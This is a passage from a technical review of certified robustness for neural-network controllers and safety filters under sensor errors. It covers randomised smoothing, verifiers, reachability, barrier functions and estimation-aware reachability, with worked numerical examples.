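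The study also does not prove a result for a whole set of perturbations. Each check seems to have used one recorded or randomly disturbed input, and Bellotti and colleagues leave ranges of inputs to future work. For a single fixed input, a verifier only confirms what running the network would show. The 1,000 tests estimate how often random noise leads to a dangerous output, but they do not rule out a worse output from an untested input.

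### What verifiers can handle now

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares neural network verifiers under common conditions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. Participants had to choose their tools' settings before seeing the final tests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again compares the tools' speed and the scale of problem they can handle on standard hardware.

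How large a network these tools can handle depends on the size of the perturbation set and on the property being verified. When the allowed error is larger, more ReLUs could be either active or inactive. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory was stable for errors up to 0.01, but about four hours for errors up to 0.1.

| Method | Network | What it computed | Time |
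|---|---|---|---|
| CARRL's linear bounds | 128 ReLUs | Lower bounds for 11 actions at one reading | 1.9 milliseconds |
| Reluplex | 300 ReLUs | Stability of one advisory, error of 0.01 / 0.1 | 6 seconds / 4 hours |
| Bak and Tran's rounding method | 45 networks of 300 ReLUs | All encounters at own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second | 32 minutes on 128 virtual processors |

Critics for control often have only a few hundred units, so linear bounds can be computed quickly enough on the machine itself. Exact proofs take so much computation that they usually have to be completed before deployment, and this also limits work on verified safety value functions.

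CARRL needs a finite list of actions because it computes a separate bound for each. With continuous actions, it would have to search for the action whose worst-case value is highest, a problem that Everett and colleagues leave open. A grid of actions is practical for one motor but not for many. Dividing the range from −1 to 1 into steps of 0.1 gives 21 actions for one motor and about 38 billion combinations for a robot with eight.

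Checking an action the actor has already proposed is much easier, because the action is fixed and only the state varies. For example, a network can represent the critic Q̂(s, a) = −|a − 2s| with two ReLUs. If the state reading is 0.5 with an error of at most 0.2, and the actor proposes a = 1, linear bounds give an exact lower bound of −0.4 on the critic's estimate, while interval propagation gives only −0.8. The controller can use a single calculation of this kind to decide whether to accept the proposed action, provided the critic's estimates are accurate throughout the range of possible states.

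## Guarantees for a whole run of the controller

A bound on each decision does not show that a whole run is safe, because a wrong action changes the next state and therefore every later reading and action. Suppose a verifier proves that sensor error never shifts the action by more than 0.1 in the system x′ = 1.2x + u. Under the policy u = −0.794x, which pulls the state back toward zero, these errors can move the state at most 0.17 from its error-free path. If the controller replays a fixed sequence of actions, action errors of the same size can move the state 18.7 from that path within 20 steps.

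When the controller chooses from a short list of actions, a verifier can try to prove that no permitted error changes any action in the run. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that this proof fails if even one step can't be verified. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being verified, only about 37% of 100-step runs can be verified in full.

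### Randomised smoothing

Kumar and colleagues avoid certifying individual steps. Their method, policy smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy receives it. The engineer runs this deliberately noisy controller many times and estimates the probability p that a run succeeds. If further errors with a total size of at most B then corrupt the readings, a run still succeeds with probability at least

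Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. B is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all steps and sensors.

If p = 0.99 and σ = B = 0.2, then Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.33 and B/σ = 1, so the guaranteed success rate is Φ(2.33 − 1) = 0.91. But B limits the error over the whole run. If the error is spread evenly over 100 steps, it can be only 0.02 per step, or 0.005 per sensor with 16 sensors. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer if the error stays at 0.02 per step.

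| Steps in the run | Total error B | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 900 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.004 |

The proof has to cover adversaries that adapt, because the controller's actions reveal something about the noise it received, and an adversary can use this to choose later errors. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an adaptive adversary can do no more damage than one that uses its whole budget, B, on a single sensor at the first step. The problem then reduces to comparing two Gaussian distributions whose centres are B apart.

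They also show that the formula is tight. In a one-step game where a single noisy reading decides between winning and losing, an error of size B lowers the success rate by exactly the predicted amount. Any better bound therefore needs assumptions about the system.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the network or the machine's dynamics, and "success" can be any yes-or-no outcome, such as completing a run without a collision. Random sensor noise already present in the test runs does not count toward B. However, the test runs must come from the system the controller will run on. If they come from a simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulator.

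Smoothing adds noise, which raises the control cost. In the earlier example with quadratic costs, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 added 0.019 to the cost per step, and this increase grows with the square of the standard deviation. Smoothing with σ = 0.2 would add 0.07 per step. To guarantee 0.91 over 100 steps with an error of 0.2 at each step, σ would have to be 2, which would add 7.4 per step, assuming that the controller could still reach p = 0.99.

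Kumar and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole, a car that must climb a hill, and the video games Pong and Freeway, estimating each certificate from 10,000 episodes. In cart-pole and a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, the guaranteed average score was higher than undefended agents achieved under attack. They found that the certificates do not scale to the length of a full game of Pong. The smoothed agents scored much higher under attack than guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack weak.

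### Certificates for returns and percentiles

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the error at each step to ε instead of limiting the total. Over H steps, the total can then reach ε√H. They give two bounds for a controller with added noise. One subtracts a penalty from the average return:

average return − (J_max − J_min) √(2/π) ε√H/σ,

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the earlier numbers give 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19. Kumar and colleagues' formula guarantees 0.91 for the same case, so this bound is very loose.

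The other bound, on percentiles, guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the return at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) without an attack. With the same numbers, this is Φ(−1), or the 16th percentile. An engineer can read the return at that percentile directly from the recorded runs. In CROP's experiments, the percentile bound was much closer than the average bound to the returns measured under attack.

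CROP also certifies single decisions of a DQN. It averages the critic's output over Gaussian noise on the input and takes the action with the highest average. If the two best averages lie at fractions q₁ and q₂ of the critic's output range, no error smaller than

(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the action. For q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, this radius is 0.03. More noise increases the factor σ but also brings the two averages closer together, so the best σ depends on the task. Freeway tolerated σ up to 1.0, while in Pong a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all controllers.

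In a deterministic environment, CROP can use these radii to give a stronger guarantee. Wherever ε exceeds the radius, it simulates every action that the error could cause and continues until it has covered all possible runs. The lowest return among them is a lower bound for every run, not just for the average. The number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million runs. For Pong, this search gave useful bounds only for small σ and small errors.

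The researchers certified DQNs trained in nine ways. RADIAL, which trains on guaranteed output bounds, had the highest certificates on Freeway, and Zhang and colleagues' penalty with convex relaxation had the highest on Pong. Some controllers achieved the same return under attack but had very different certificates.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) certifies the average return by replacing the set of permitted errors with a set of probability distributions close to the error-free one, then finding the worst distribution by convex optimisation. This extends the certificates to other measures of error size and to disturbed actions. The paper reports higher lower bounds and less computation than earlier methods.

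### Training for a better certificate

Smoothed controllers usually train with the same Gaussian noise they receive in operation. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) argue in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that training this way does not directly improve the certificate. The guaranteed return falls quickly to zero as the permitted error grows, and even for small errors it is far below the same controller's return without added noise.

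Their method, CAMP, trains a DQN to increase the error it can provably tolerate. Let r₁ be the lowest return in a sample of runs, and let P be a lower bound on the probability of earning at least r₁. The expected return then stays at or above a target ξ if the total error is at most

σ[Φ⁻¹(P) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r₁)].

For r₁ = 100, P = 0.99, ξ = 80 and σ = 0.2, the permitted total is 0.30. Gradient descent cannot optimise this expression, because P comes from counting runs. CAMP therefore uses a substitute that sums similar margins at individual steps.

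Changing the critic in this way can make it overestimate returns. CAMP therefore trains a separate reference network by ordinary Q-learning, and trains the main network to imitate the reference network's choices while increasing its own margin. Wang and colleagues report up to twice the certified return of earlier methods. The method applies only to controllers with a finite list of actions.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead train the controller to avoid variable returns. They replace the average of the return R with

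(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0.

This measure gives more weight to bad runs. With β = −5, a controller that earns a return of 1 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest scores 0.45, although its average return is 0.9. A controller that earns 0.9 in every run scores 0.9. As β approaches 0, the measure approaches the ordinary average.

The researchers extended ReCePS to certify this measure and varied β separately in training and testing. In a lunar lander simulation, risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially for large errors. The bounds rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8. Cart-pole and a machine maintenance problem showed the same pattern, even when the test measured only the average return.

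The maintenance problem suggests a reason. A machine wears out over time, and early maintenance costs 2 while failure costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers this threshold. Li, Panda and Xiang explain that a badly worn machine then gets repaired even if the reading is somewhat wrong. A lower threshold also makes mistakes less harmful, because small errors change the decision only near the threshold, where the machine is now further from failure. With too much risk aversion, the controller repairs so early that the cost of extra maintenance outweighs this benefit.

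The derivation assumes that only the first reading is wrong. For the Gaussian noise and error measures in these experiments, a theorem by Kumar and colleagues extends the guarantee to errors spread over a whole run. It shows that such errors cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than an error of the same total size in the first reading alone could. The certificates still describe returns, so a controller could improve its bound without crashing less often.

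### Searching for an unsafe run

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, certify safety directly. They argue that return mixes safety with efficiency, and that engineers care mainly about safety in the rare cases when someone manipulates a sensor. Their algorithm, TASC, searches for the largest ε such that no sequence of errors up to ε can bring the machine into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

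The controller uses one network to estimate the positions of other vehicles from a camera image and another, a DQN's critic, to score actions. At each state, TASC bounds the position estimates for all images within ε of the true one. It then bounds the critic's scores over that range of estimates and keeps every action that could have the highest score. It simulates each of these actions and repeats the process from the resulting states. If it finds no unsafe state, it tries a larger ε.

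If the bounds on the networks are valid, the search covers every action that an error could cause, so the result is a proof. Loose bounds add actions that no real error could cause, so the certified ε may be too low but never too high.

TASC needs a simulator that can apply any action from any state the search reaches and produce the corresponding camera image, but it does not need equations for the dynamics. It also requires a known starting state and a deterministic system. If another driver could respond in several ways, the search would need a branch for each response. Because the search relies on a simulator, the proof covers a real road only as far as the simulator matches it.

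Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated driving scenarios, over 5, 10 and 15 steps. They counted a state as unsafe if there was a collision or another vehicle was less than one unit away. The search examined less than 5% of all possible action sequences at 5 steps and less than 0.001% at 15 steps, because most errors cannot change most actions.

Ordinary training earned consistently high rewards, but neither it nor standard adversarial training gave a meaningful safety certificate. A hybrid method, which trained the complete controller with RADIAL and separately trained the position network to stay accurate under image errors, did well on both reward and certified safety in all three scenarios. RADIAL alone was among the best methods in some cases and relatively poor in others.

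### The smallest error that causes a failure

A related search finds the exact error at which a controller first becomes unsafe. Suppose a car that should brake can crash in only two ways. In one, a sensor error of 0.3 makes it coast, and an error of 0.1 makes it coast again at the next step. In the other, errors of 0.2 and then 0.4 make it coast twice. The largest error is 0.3 in the first crash and 0.4 in the second, so the car is safe as long as every error stays below 0.3.

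Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, automate this comparison. A network verifier finds the smallest error that would cause each action in each state, and the algorithm always continues with the run whose maximum error so far is smallest. The first unsafe run it reaches therefore has the smallest possible maximum error. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound on that error. The search can also work backwards from a collision if the simulator can run in reverse.

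The table gives the smallest errors the researchers found, as a percentage of each input's range.

| System | Smallest error that led to failure |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 0.63% |
| Cart-pole, within 15 steps | 1.6% |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | 7.1% |

Each search covers only one starting or final state. The figures are the lowest among the states tested, so an untested state could have a lower figure. The ACAS Xu figure also excludes encounters that end in a collision even with perfect sensors. Bak and Tran had found such encounters with the original networks. When only the intruder's relative angle could be wrong, an error of about 5 degrees was enough to cause a collision.

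No failure in the experiments came from a single wrong reading. For ACAS Xu and the formation task, most unsafe runs needed errors in more than 75% of their steps. Testing a controller with occasional bad readings could therefore miss the danger from a persistent bias.

The exact minimum also shows how much ordinary attacks can overstate robustness. On cart-pole, Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary first caused a failure at an error of 1.65%, close to the true minimum of 1.6%, but did not succeed every time until the error reached 2.5%. Two simpler attacks caused their first failures at 13.2% and 14.7%. Testing with only those two would have overestimated the controller's tolerance by a factor of about eight.

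The method needs a finite list of actions, so for the formation task Krish and colleagues replaced the continuous controls with 16 combinations. When they replayed the harmful readings on the original continuous controller, the aircraft came closer together but never collided, so a result for one version does not automatically apply to the other.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis handles continuous actions and many starting states at once. It tracks a set of states instead of a single state, and at each step it computes a new set that contains every state the machine could then be in. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the number of steps computed. The method requires equations for the dynamics and bounds on the controller's network.

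The sets can grow far too large if the calculation ignores the link between state and action. Suppose x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the policy is u = −0.794x, and the sensor error e is between −0.1 and 0.1. Substituting the policy, applied to the noisy measurement, into x′ = 1.2x + u gives x′ = 0.406x − 0.794e. After ten steps, x lies between about −0.134 and 0.134. If the analysis instead computes separate ranges for x and u and adds them, it includes cases where x and u are both large and positive, which the policy never produces. Its range for x after ten steps is about −576 to 576.

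The linear bounds used for critics reduce this problem by keeping the action as a function of the state. Each step still adds some error. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces this error but requires more computation.

### Value functions that decrease along a run

Smoothing and search cover a limited number of steps. A Lyapunov function can cover an unlimited number. It is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step, so the state must approach the target. Under suitable conditions, a value function has this property. In a deterministic system without discounting, the remaining cost V satisfies

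V(x′) = V(x) − c,

where c is the cost of the current step. If every state except the target costs something, V falls until the machine arrives.

Discounting weakens this argument. The equation becomes V(x′) = (V(x) − c)/γ, so V falls only if c is greater than (1 − γ)V(x). For γ = 0.99, the cost of each step must be more than 1% of the predicted total. A critic that predicts only the discounted cost of a final crash does not meet this condition, so it does not serve as a Lyapunov function, although it can warn of danger. In the earlier example, the predicted cost is 0.80 at x = 5.1 and rises by about 1% per step until the machine fails.

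When the sensor error is bounded, the state is still guaranteed to approach a region around the target, but not the target itself. For the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u, with the policy u = −kx and a sensor error of at most 0.1, the table shows how far from zero the state can remain in the long run.

| Gain k | Factor per step without error | Largest lasting distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | no limit |
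| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1.60 | −0.40 | 0.27 |
| 2.00 | −0.80 | 1.00 |

In the first row, V never falls, so nothing offsets the error. This is why the policy u = −0.2x failed earlier under a constant bias of 0.2. With a gain of 0.794 and the same limits on u, a machine that starts at 4.9 under this bias returns to about 0.27 and stays there.

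The same argument works for a learned policy with a Lipschitz constant L_π and a sensor error of at most ε. If the next state moves by at most L_u per unit of action and V has a slope of at most L_V, the error raises V at the next step by at most L_V L_u L_π ε. V still falls wherever it would fall by more than this without the error. The engineer must also check that the machine cannot leave the region where these constants hold.

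The table shows that reducing L_π can weaken this guarantee, although the bound seems to improve as L_π shrinks. Here L_π equals the gain, and reducing it from 0.79 to 0.25 almost quadruples the lasting distance. Training that only penalises changes in the action can therefore make the guarantee worse.

A trained critic's estimate may rise at some steps. To rule this out, a proof must cover every state in the region, for example by dividing the region into small boxes and bounding V̂(x′) − V̂(x) in each. Computing these bounds requires a model of the dynamics, and the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables. The proof must also exclude a region around the target, because sensor error can make V rise there.

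### Controllers that estimate the state

Many controllers use output feedback, meaning they act on a filter's estimate of the state. The Lyapunov function then has to include both the state x and the estimation error z. Suppose the filter reduces z to 0.4z at each step, and the controller applies u = −0.794 times the estimated state. If the machine is at x = 0 but the estimate is off by 1, the controller pushes it to a distance of 0.79 from zero, so any function that measures only that distance increases. But the combined function |x| + 2|z| falls from 2 to 1.59. Verifying such a neural controller means proving this kind of decrease for the controller and filter together, over all combinations of state and estimation error in the region.

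Even an optimal estimator can make the controller fragile. The control engineer John Doyle proved in 1978 that combining the optimal linear controller with the optimal estimator, the Kalman filter, gives no guaranteed stability margin. His example has two states and a sensor that measures only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu.

Here m is the strength of the actuator, which the design assumes to be 1. Suppose the running cost is 60(x₁ + x₂)² + u², random disturbances of intensity 60 push both states equally, and the sensor noise has intensity 1. With perfect knowledge of both states, the optimal controller keeps the system stable for any m above 0.2. With the Kalman filter, the system is stable only for m between 0.93 and 1.01, so an actuator 2% stronger than expected makes it unstable. If the cost weight and the disturbance intensity both rise from 60 to 10,000, the upper limit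 falls to about 1.0001.

Doyle's controller is fragile because its filter uses the assumed model to predict how each action changes the state. A learned policy with memory can have the same weakness, since training it on this problem with m fixed at 1 would reward it for behaving the same way. Engineers therefore need to test such policies with sensor noise and a changed actuator at the same time.

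## Safety filters that act on estimated states

Even without a proof that the controller stays safe for a whole run, a safety filter can check each action before the controller carries it out and switch to a backup policy if necessary. On a real machine the filter works from an estimated state, so a wrong estimate can make it approve an action that leads to a crash. The value network can also be wrong when the estimate is right, and that error needs a different remedy.

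### The worst future margin

Let h(s) be the safety margin in state s, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative numbers for failure. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will meet from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible. The worst margin of a run is either the present one or the worst still to come, so

V(s) = min( h(s), max over a of V(s′) ).

A negative V(s) means that the machine can no longer avoid failure.

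A car driving straight at a wall can brake at 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so at distance d its safety value is V = d − v²/10. At 20 m and 14 m/s, V is 20 − 19.6 = 0.4, and the car can stop 40 centimetres short of the wall. If it brakes fully, V stays at 0.4 until it stops. If it coasts for a tenth of a second first, it is 18.6 m from the wall at the same speed, and V is −1.0.

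The equation alone does not determine V. If h never falls below −100, for instance, the constant function V = −100 also satisfies it. Learning methods therefore usually add a discount. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, train a network Q on the target

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ min( h(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ).

This discounted version has exactly one solution, and standard algorithms such as DDPG can learn it. But it also gives weight to the large safety margins before a crash. A car 19.1 m from the wall at 14 m/s hits it even under full braking, and the true V is −0.5. With 0.1 s steps and γ = 0.98, the discount Huriot and colleagues use, the discounted value is +2.9. It turns negative only when γ is much closer to 1 (−0.3 at γ = 0.999), which is why many methods raise γ toward 1 during training.

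In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) place the discount differently, multiplying the margin at step t of a reach-avoid problem by γᵗ. This shrinks later margins but never changes their sign, so a positive value still means that the machine can reach its target safely. If γL_f is below 1, where L_f limits how fast the dynamics spread neighbouring states apart, the value also has a Lipschitz constant no larger than that of the margins. Without the discount, the value can jump at the boundary of the safe set. However, the discount gives late successes tiny values. At γ = 0.95, reaching the target after 100 steps multiplies the margin by 0.006, and a small network error can then flip the sign.

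### Switching rules and barrier functions

The simplest filter executes the proposed action a if Q(s, a) is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. For the car at 20 m, coasting has a value of −1.0 and full braking has a value of 0.4, so if the proposed action is to coast, a filter with threshold 0 brakes instead.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, train such a filter with ordinary Q-learning and a reward that is positive in safe states, grows with distance from the unsafe region, and includes a large penalty for entering it. Discounting would make a fixed penalty fade over a long run, so they let the penalty grow with the time step t as 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 273 at step 100 and about 15,000 at step 500, so the network has to fit values of very different sizes. They prove that a threshold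 of 0 keeps the machine safe if Q is exact. This guarantee does not hold for a learned Q, and they recommend raising the threshold to compensate. They tested the filter in two simulations and on a soft robotic limb.

Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function B that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies a second condition: wherever B(s) ≥ 0, some action leads to a next state with

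B(s′) ≥ (1 − α) B(s), for a fixed α above 0 and at most 1.

A controller that always picks such an action never lets B become negative, so it never enters an unsafe state. The safety value V can serve as B, because the best action never lowers it. The condition also lets a filter intervene gradually. With α = 0.1 per tenth-of-a-second step, the car at 14 m/s may coast while V is at least 14, since coasting lowers V by 1.4 per step. Below that, the filter requires some braking, and at V = 7 it requires half the maximum. A threshold filter would instead brake fully, but only at the last moment.

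*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) derives a barrier function from an ordinary value function. The controller earns a reward of 1 for every safe step, and the run ends at the first violation. With γ = 0.99, the optimal value is 100 in every state from which the machine can stay safe forever, and at most 9.6 in states from which it must fail within 10 steps. Subtracting a threshold between these two values gives a barrier function. With a suitable threshold, the proof holds for network errors of up to about 45 in any state.

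The proof requires an upper limit on how long a machine that can no longer avoid failure can take to fail. The car meets this condition if its speed is limited. The earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u does not, because such a machine can take arbitrarily many steps to fail if it starts close enough to the boundary at x = 5.

This large tolerance for network error comes with a drawback when sensors are noisy. Raising the threshold does not add any distance from danger, because the optimal value is 100 in every safe state, however close that state is to the boundary. The worst-margin value does measure the remaining distance in metres, but it tolerates less network error. At V = 0.4, an error of 0.5 is enough to flip its sign.

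Tan and colleagues also show that neither the average return nor the temporal-difference error indicates whether a critic is a good barrier function. They trained DQNs on cart-pole and measured the share of states in which each critic satisfied the two barrier conditions. A plain network had an average return of 493 and satisfied the conditions in 48% of states. A network whose output was limited to the possible range had an average return of 500 and satisfied them in 75%. It also classed 48% of states as safe, compared with 77% for the plain network.

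### A margin for sensor error

Suppose the car's sensors can be off by 1 m and 0.5 m/s. They read 20 m and 14 m/s, so V at the reading is 0.4. The true state could be 19 m and 14.5 m/s, where V is −2.0. Even with full braking from that state, the car would hit the wall at 4.5 m/s, so the filter has to act earlier.

If V has a Lipschitz constant L and the reading ŝ is within ε of the true state s, then V(s) ≥ V(ŝ) − Lε. The true state is certain to be recoverable if

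V(ŝ) ≥ Lε.

To approve an action, the filter applies the same test to Q(ŝ, a), which covers the state that the action leads to.

The size of the margin depends on how the engineer measures the error. In the car example, V changes by 1 per metre of distance and by at most 2.9 per m/s of speed, for speeds up to 14.5 m/s. Treating each sensor separately gives a margin of 1 × 1 + 2.9 × 0.5 = 2.45 m, very close to the exact worst case of 2.43 m. Using the Euclidean length of the combined error gives 3.43 m. A single margin that is valid for measured speeds up to 30 m/s must be 4.05 m, which is 1.6 m more than necessary at 14 m/s. The filter can also use the linear bounds described earlier to compute the lowest value around each reading, instead of applying a fixed margin.

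The rule fails where V has no finite slope. In the system x′ = 1.2x + u, where h = 10 − x, V drops from 5 at the boundary x = 5 to at most 0 just above it. Li and colleagues' discounted value can avoid such a jump, but the rule then rejects many good states. With γ = 0.95, a state from which a machine reaches its target after 50 steps with a margin of 1 has a value of at most 0.077. If L is 1, the rule accepts that state only if the sensor error is below 0.077.

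A margin also makes the filter brake unnecessarily. The table shows readings of the approaching car at 14 m/s. The last column gives the chance that the car can no longer stop in time, assuming that all combinations of sensor errors within the limits are equally likely.

| Measured distance | V at the reading | Chance that the true V is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 19.6 m | 0 | 50% |
| 20.0 m | 0.4 | 36% |
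| 20.6 m | 1.0 | 18% |
| 21.6 m | 2.0 | 1.6% |
| 22.03 m | 2.43 | 0 |

At a reading of 21.6 m, the rule already requires full braking, although the car could still stop from 98% of the possible true states. If the driver was about to turn off the road, the braking was unnecessary. An engineer who accepts a 1.6% risk at that reading can use a smaller margin, but then needs to know the error's distribution as well as its limits.

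The margin guarantees that a safe action exists, but not that the backup policy will find it. The backup picks the action â that is best for the reading. Its value in the true state is at least

Q(s, â) ≥ Q(ŝ, â) − Lε = V(ŝ) − Lε ≥ V(s) − 2Lε,

if L also limits the slope of Q. The true safety value can therefore fall by up to 2Lε at every step while the backup is in control. The braking car loses nothing, because full braking is the best response in every dangerous state. But if a car can swerve around a pole on either side, an error in its lateral position can send it toward the side with less room. CARRL's rule, which takes the action with the highest guaranteed value, is one way to choose a backup action under uncertainty.

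### Tracking the estimator's uncertainty

A fixed ε suits a sensor whose accuracy never changes. Many estimators are less accurate in some places, such as far from a radio beacon, and a margin large enough for those places is too large elsewhere.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) divides earlier barrier methods by how they handle estimation error. Some, including the measurement-robust control barrier functions of Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2021), tighten the barrier condition using a fixed bound on the error. Others use the error's probability distribution. In both cases, the guarantee applies to a barrier function or backup set that the user must supply.

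How the designer tightens the condition greatly affects how strict the filter is. For the car with α = 0.1, suppose the filter uses the worst possible V(s′) on one side of the condition and the worst possible V(s) on the other. This counts the same sensor error twice, in opposite directions, so at 14 m/s even full braking fails unless V at the reading is at least 46. If the filter instead checks both sides for the same true state, full braking passes whenever the true V is not negative, and a V of 2.43 at the reading is enough.

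Paudel and Borquez compute a new safety value that depends on the estimate and its covariance, which describes the expected size of the estimation error in each direction. They change the ordinary calculation in two ways. First, they reduce the margin h by κ standard deviations of the position error in its worst direction. If that standard deviation is 0.2 m and κ is 3, an obstacle 2 m away counts as 1.4 m away. Second, they simulate how the estimator will behave. Its covariance follows known equations, but each new measurement also shifts the estimate by an unpredictable amount. The calculation treats the unexpected part of the measurement as if an opponent chose it, within a limit of κ standard deviations.

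If the resulting value is positive, the true position is outside the failure set with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−κ²/2) in two dimensions. This bound is 0.989 for κ = 3 and 0.865 for κ = 2. The proof assumes that the error is Gaussian with the covariance given by the estimator, so an unmodeled constant sensor bias invalidates it. The guarantee also applies to only one moment at a time. With κ = 3, a 1.1% chance of failure at each of 50 moments allows up to a 56% chance of at least one failure. Paudel and Borquez list a guarantee for whole runs as a next step.

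The method was tested in three simulations with κ = 3. In the first, an evader had to escape a pursuer that had access to the true positions and used the worst-case turn. In the second, a quadrotor flew past an obstacle in strong wind. In the third, a car drove away from the beacon that measured its position. The table compares the new filter with an ordinary filter that treats the estimate as the true state, and with the same ordinary filter plus a constant margin based on the largest covariance considered.

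| Simulation | Measure | Trusts the estimate | Constant margin | Estimation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit (middle starting uncertainty) | Collisions | 26.9% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| | Runs with an intervention | 21% | 64% | 99% |
| Quadrotor | Collisions | 70.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | Total change to the controls | 3.47 | 3.61 | 2.93 |
| Car | Collisions | 61.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Time steps with an intervention | 19% | 49% | 29% |

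Trusting the estimate was clearly dangerous. In the pursuit, the ordinary filter lowered the collision rate by only about one percentage point compared with no filter, because it acted too late. The evidence against a constant margin is weaker. For the quadrotor and the car, a large constant margin also prevented every collision, though it interfered more than the new method. The constant margin failed often only in the pursuit, because corrections to the estimate used up the margin during the encounter.

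The pursuit also shows how much the caution can restrict a machine. The set of estimated positions that the filter treats as unsafe was on average 14 to 37 times as large as with perfect sensors. Paudel and Borquez deliberately chose very noisy sensors to make the effect visible, so the filter should be less restrictive on a machine with better sensors.

Adding the covariance to the state makes the problem too large to solve exactly on a grid. The quadrotor's value function, for example, has nine inputs. The researchers therefore trained neural networks with DeepReach, a method that fits the reachability equation at randomly chosen states. On a part of the pursuit problem small enough to solve on a grid, the network marked about 4% to 9% of the unsafe set as safe. The probability guarantee holds for the exact value function and does not cover these errors.

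### Certifying what the network has learned

If the network's value is wrong by at most e in every state, a filter can allow for both this error and the error in the state estimate by requiring V̂(ŝ) ≥ Lε + e. But e is as hard to determine as the critic error α in CARRL's certificate.

Li and colleagues get around the problem by certifying the result of the learned policy without relying on the critic. Starting from the reading, they simulate the policy's actions on a model without disturbances. They then bound how far the true state can be from the simulated one after t steps:

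Δₜ = L_fᵗ ε + (1 + L_f + … + L_fᵗ⁻¹) L_d ε_d,

where ε is the error in the starting state, ε_d the largest disturbance, and L_d the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the disturbance. At each step they subtract the Lipschitz constant of the margin times Δₜ from the simulated margin. If the reduced safety margins stay positive until the reduced target margin is positive too, every state within ε of the reading can reach the target safely. A poor policy may fail to earn the certificate, but it cannot make the certificate false.

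The guarantee is deterministic and covers a ball of starting states, so it suits a bounded sensor error. It also specifies a fixed sequence of actions that works from every state in the ball. A controller that replays this sequence no longer uses its sensors, so later sensor errors cannot affect it. The guarantee assumes that the Lipschitz constants and the disturbance bound are correct.

The growth of Δₜ limits how far ahead the method can certify. When the braking car replays 28 steps of full braking, its starting errors of 1 m in position and 0.5 m/s in speed produce a position error of at most 1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 2.4 m. The formula gives 4.5 m because it assumes that the whole error grows at the fastest possible rate in every step. Li and colleagues also give a tighter method based on second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimisation. Both methods were fast enough to run ten times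 a second in their examples.

The main test was a race between two small drones, in which the one behind had to overtake the other and fly through a gate. The other drone's acceleration was uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². In simulation, the learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of the starting states that the network had classified as safe, and from all sampled starting states in the certified set. Some of the difference is because the certified states are easier. A competing method based on SAC also did better on them, with a success rate of 99.5%, compared with 80.1% on the states the network had classified as safe.

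The researchers tested the policy on real drones from 50 certified starting states, and it succeeded from all of them. They excluded a few crashes caused by a weak battery or by sunlight disturbing the motion-capture tracking. This exclusion is fair for a test of the theorem, which assumes a bounded error, but it means the experiment doesn't cover the sensor failures that a deployed drone would have to survive.

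### Learning from the safe side

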